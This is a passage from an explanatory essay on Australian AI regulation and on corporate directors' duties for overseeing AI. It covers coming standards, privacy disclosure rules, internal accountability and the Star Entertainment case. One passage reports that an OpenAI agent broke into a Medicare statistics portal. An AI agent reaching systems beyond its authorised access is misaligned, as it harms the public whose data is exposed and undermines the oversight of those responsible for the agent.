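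Legislation returned to the agenda in July 2026, with a different target. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* announced standards for large data centres and AI training, which the government expects to legislate early in 2027. According to the *Office of AI* page of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), an office set up on 15 July will design them. PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), covers matters such as energy, water use and the effect on household bills. Baker McKenzie, in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), expects the standards to guide the responsible use of AI as well, but notes that their scope and content are still to be developed.

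The plans grew after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI did not report the incident to the government until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised an AI safety regulator and standards, backed by financial penalties, for every frontier AI company (those with the most advanced models) that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

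The Australian Computer Society, whose AI ethics committee Leonard chaired at the time of his 2021 interview, responded much as he might have. Its chief executive said that frameworks work only when capable professionals put them into practice, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

Even the wider proposals would not apply to the retail chain, because it neither runs a large data centre nor develops a frontier model. The chain must still obey privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care may add to its obligations, but the next duty to affect it begins on 10 December 2026.

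From that date, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The business adviser Mark Neely (2026) explains in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the rule covers decisions that software makes, or plays a substantial part in making, if they could significantly affect a person. He adds that the privacy regulator reads this broadly, so a decision can still be covered when a person reviews the output. The chain would therefore probably have to disclose its ranking tool, even though store managers choose whom to interview. However, the Act has long exempted most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, which leaves out many of the small firms Leonard worries about. The rule also requires only disclosure, so a chain that had never tested its tool could comply by adding a paragraph to its privacy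 policy.

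## Responsibility inside the company and directors' duties

If no law makes a company test its software, someone inside the company has to insist on it. In the SCL essay, Leonard sets out four organisational requirements, which he thinks apply whenever an organisation faces legal obligations or evolving standards of good behaviour:

1. The board and senior managers understand what the law and the public expect of the organisation, and so what they must manage and oversee themselves, especially in strategy and risk.
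2. The organisation names people with the right skills and gives them the power to act.
3. Those people have methods and tools that let them find and reduce risks reliably, in a way that others can verify.
4. The governance of data and analytics is part of everyday business practice and project management.

Leonard says that the four apply to organisations of every size and in every industry, though a start-up will meet them differently from a large company with settled procedures. He goes into most detail about the named people. Their responsibility, skills, incentives, sanctions, reporting lines and escalation criteria (the rules for when someone must take a problem to a more senior person) have to fit together. If a bank makes a lending manager responsible for the fairness of its loan-approval tool but ties her bonus to the number of loans the tool approves, she has a financial incentive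 to overlook problems.

### Why naming people matters

Leonard thinks an organisation's accountability often means little until particular people are accountable, because people decide less responsibly when they see the consequences as an externality, a problem for somebody else. For example, a bank might use shareholders' money to pay compensation for a bad lending tool years later, after the executives who approved it have left with their bonuses.

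His main example is the weak position of risk staff, which the banking royal commission noted. He told UNSW BusinessThink that an organisation which regards ethics as a cost rather than an integral part of making profits will "almost by definition" get bad results, because it undervalues risk management. Risk staff are in a weaker position than profit centres because a manager who launches a product can point to the revenue, while a risk officer who delays it can seldom prove that the delay prevented anything.

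Leonard says he could give an example from any sector, but the banks are the only one in the interview. Their case also suggests that making someone responsible and giving them a title is not enough, since the banks did have people whose job was to assess risk. Leonard mentions that some organisations now appoint a chief data officer or a customer experience officer to connect teams that do not understand one another. Such an officer may help the teams talk, but will have little effect on a profitable, harmful project unless they have the power to stop it.

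### The three lines of defence

Leonard wants AI governance to fit a company's existing risk management. He mentions the three lines of defence, a model that the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Operating staff are the first line because they take risks and manage them from day to day. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set rules and challenge the operating staff. Internal auditors, the third line, report to the board on whether the other two are doing this work.

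The essay does not assign AI tasks to each line. At the bank, the lending team could own the loan tool and test it on past applications. Risk staff could set the highest acceptable error rate and block the launch if the tool exceeds it. Auditors could later examine a sample of files to check whether the lending team ran the tests.

AI can weaken the position of risk staff further. The people who understand a model best often work in the team that built it, so a risk officer may have to ask that team whether her criticism makes sense. An auditor can confirm that a test report exists without knowing whether the test was any good. Risk and audit teams therefore need the skills and methods Leonard describes just as much as the technology team does.

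### The danger of scapegoats

A company could use Leonard's advice to protect its senior people. It might name a junior data scientist as the owner of the loan tool, let a sales executive set the launch date, and dismiss the data scientist when the tool fails.

Leonard does not discuss this danger directly, but the essay contains much of an answer. He wants organisations to empower the people they name, so someone who cannot delay the launch is the wrong person to name. He says good governance "should seldom be a matter for specialists alone" and often works only when it involves people at several levels and in several roles. He also wants people to be praised when things go right, which would mean the job involves more than taking blame.

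A company that takes this seriously would check whether the data scientist can stop the tool, has the money to test it, and can reach the board without going through the sales executive. If not, it should name someone more senior. But the essay offers no way to prevent a cynical company from naming the data scientist anyway.

### What the Corporations Act requires

Neither version of Leonard's essay mentions the Corporations Act, so readers must infer how his requirements relate to directors' duties. Section 180(1) requires directors and other officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. The duty therefore requires more oversight from the board of a bank that uses software to decide on loans than from the board of a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus.

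The Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell (2026), notes in his 21 May lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that the circumstances include any actual or potential breach of the law by the company. If a company is liable for misusing AI, for example by breaching privacy or copyright law, its directors may be liable too.

Section 180(2), the business judgment rule, protects directors whose decisions turn out badly if they decided in good faith, for a proper purpose and without a material personal interest. They must also have informed themselves as far as they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. On current authority, the directors have to prove that they met all these conditions.

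The rule covers only decisions that somebody actually made. Bell cites an earlier judgment that a director who neglected safeguards, without considering what they should be, had made no business judgment. A bank board that never discussed the loan tool could not rely on the rule, but one that studied the tool's error rate and accepted it for an arguable reason probably could.

Section 189 deals with reliance on other people. A court presumes that a director reasonably relied on information or advice if it came from one of these sources:

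- an employee whom the director reasonably believed to be reliable and competent
- a professional adviser or expert working within their competence
- another director or officer, on a matter within their authority
- a board committee on which the director did not serve

The director must also have acted in good faith and independently assessed the information. Anyone challenging the director can still prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

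Under section 190, directors generally remain responsible for how a delegate uses a formally delegated power, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate was reliable and competent and would respect directors' duties. This gives some protection against scapegoating, because a board cannot excuse itself by blaming a delegate it had no good reason to trust.

### Overseeing the company's AI

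Bell distinguishes a company's use of AI in its business from directors' use of AI in their own work. Directors can fail at either without failing at the other. A director who never uses a chatbot may still neglect the company's AI loan tool, while another may understand the tool well but read only an AI summary of the board papers.

The most important recent case on oversight is *ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued eleven directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment, according to the case summary in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*. Bright Law's *Liability of company directors in high-risk businesses* identifies two main issues. Star had dealt with Macau junket operators, businesses that bring gamblers to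 casinos, despite the criminal risks. It had also given its bank, NAB, misleading statements about the use of China UnionPay debit cards for gambling.

On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Matt Bekier, the former chief executive, had breached his duty of care and diligence in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). ASIC also proved all three of its claims against Paula Martin, the former company secretary and general counsel. Two other executives had already admitted liability. ASIC lost its case against the former chairman and the other non-executive directors.

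Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues report in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) that in June the judge ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years. The judge ordered Martin to pay a penalty of A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years. They must also pay 45 per cent of ASIC's costs, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

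The non-executive directors won because they could rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to bring serious risks to them, and neither did so. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that some of the relevant information did reach the board, but sometimes in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. Justice Lee applied the principle that directors may rely on management without checking until they know, or with ordinary care would have known, facts that make such reliance unreasonable. According to LSJ, the non-executive directors narrowly avoided liability, and the court sharply criticised them for insufficient scrutiny.

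The bank's directors might have a similar defence if management assured them that the loan tool worked well and put its worrying error rate in an appendix. This supports Leonard's emphasis on escalation criteria and reporting lines, since a board may never learn of a problem that executives don't report. The case also shows that senior executives can be personally liable, since the two people who lost at trial were the chief executive and the company's top lawyer.

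The defence has limits. Justice Lee wrote that directors cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter within the board's responsibilities. Bell thinks one could argue that a company's use of AI to help make decisions is now such a matter, and that directors need close knowledge of it. He raised this argument in a lecture, which does not bind courts.

Regulators have also pushed boards in this direction. In an October 2024 report, ASIC told directors to be aware of their companies' use of AI and the reasonably foreseeable risks. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the industry on 30 April 2026. Bell quotes its warnings that AI adoption was moving fast while "governance maturity is lagging", and that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management effectively.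 The letter does not change section 180(1), but a bank director who has read the letter would find it harder to claim that they had no reason to question the loan tool.

Some of the obligations predate the letter. *AI risks failures and consequences* (2025), an article in the *Australian Journal of Corporate Law*, argues that many existing requirements apply to AI governance. APRA's operational risk standard, for example, does not mention AI, but Bell expects AI to complicate the heavy obligations the standard puts on directors.

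### When directors use AI themselves

Justice Lee also discussed how directors might cope with very large volumes of board papers. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, he thought new technology may help if directors use it in a principled and transparent way. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* reports that he thought many directors were already using AI informally to prepare for meetings, and that he warned that technology "cannot displace judgment". He wanted boards to adopt formal policies and not just "wink at" informal use. According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, management should be open about using AI to prepare papers, and directors should be open about using it to digest them.

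The judge did not need these remarks to decide the case. The breaches took place between 2017 and 2019, according to Practice Source's *Australia* (2026), and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Such remarks are obiter dicta, which other judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Bell endorsed the advice on transparency and formal policies, which makes it more likely to influence later cases.

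Bell notes that only a human adult can be a director of an Australian company, and that directors can delegate their powers only to persons. Section 189 likewise covers advice that a person gives or prepares, so in Bell's view a director who relies directly on a chatbot's answer probably cannot use the presumption. If an employee prepares the advice with AI, the director may need reasonable grounds to believe that the employee understands the subject and can use AI responsibly. The director must still assess the advice independently, which is difficult when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

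Leonard suggests that boards require management to disclose when it has used AI to prepare a report or recommendation, how it obtained and checked the output, and whether it considers the output reliable. He also thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could rely on the business judgment rule, because the rational belief the rule requires must be the director's own.

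Some academics warn that directors may also make the mistake of using AI too little. Patrick O'Malley argues that courts will increasingly ask whether directors used all the AI tools that could have improved their information. Bell accepts that directors may benefit from consulting suitable tools, especially when a decision involves large volumes of data. But he thinks requiring a board to use AI to search everything available online may be too prescriptive, and that the board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

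A Delaware case shows how badly a senior executive can use a chatbot. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought a studio and faced a further payment of US$250 million if the studio's games earned enough. Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid the payment, but its legal team warned him that dismissing key employees for cause would not end the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then consulted ChatGPT and followed almost all its recommendations. The court found that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing key employees without valid cause and improperly taking control of the studio. The chief executive had deleted the chat logs, but ChatGPT's outputs still became evidence at trial. Bell acknowledges that the case was not about directors' duties. A rule that a person must review AI output would not have helped much, because the person reviewing it was the chief executive,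 who had already been warned by lawyers and wanted the advice ChatGPT gave him.

For practical guidance, Bell recommends the publications of the Australian Institute of Company Directors, including *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024), which the institute wrote with the Human Technology Institute at UTS, and *AI Use by Directors and Boards* (December 2025), which Justice Lee cited. In the 2025 report, a law-firm partner warns that if AI tools transcribe meetings, opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the transcripts, the company may accidentally lose its right to keep legal advice confidential, and directors may speak less frankly. According to the institute's separate joint statement on minutes, a board needs to record the key points of discussion and the broad reasons for its decisions, but not every word.

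Public documents show little about what boards do. In April 2026, Bell's researchers looked at the published board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies, and none mentioned generative AI. Many of these companies say they have internal AI policies, so the charters do not prove that the boards have ignored the subject.

### How Leonard's requirements compare with the law

Leonard's requirement that boards understand what others expect of the organisation is the one closest to the law. Justice Lee described an "irreducible requirement" that directors take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. Directors do not all have to be experts. The bank's directors need not know how to build the loan tool, but they should probably know which decisions it makes, how often it is wrong and who can switch it off.

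Naming skilled people would help directors who rely on section 189. If the bank's head of risk has the right training, real authority and direct access to the board, its directors have reasonable grounds to trust her reports. Leonard goes further than the Act, which does not require companies to align bonuses with good governance or to praise cautious staff. But if the directors learn that sales executives routinely overrule the head of risk, it may become unreasonable to keep relying on management's assurances.

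Leonard also wants methods whose results others can verify, which is more than directors normally need, because they may rely on competent managers without verification. Such methods would still help directors assess a report independently, because they could see what the bank tested, what limit it had set, which tests failed and whether it had followed a voluntary standard, which a court might consider.

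The requirement to build governance into everyday projects goes furthest beyond the legal duties of non-executive directors, who do not have to take part in operations, and is closer to those of a chief executive. It may also matter to listed companies, which must promptly disclose important information to the market. Bell cites a case in which the court said a company may count as aware of an opinion it ought to have formed if reasonable information systems would have brought the information to an officer's attention.

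The legal duty and Leonard's requirements differ most in whom they protect. Directors owe the duty under section 180(1) to the company, so harm to other people matters mainly when it could damage the company through lawsuits, penalties or a loss of reputation. Leonard is concerned with the harm itself, including harm to vulnerable people who may never complain. The retail chain's directors might have met their legal duty without meeting Leonard's requirements if the chain's tool unfairly but lawfully rejected a few hundred job applicants and they had reasonably concluded that the risk to the company was small.
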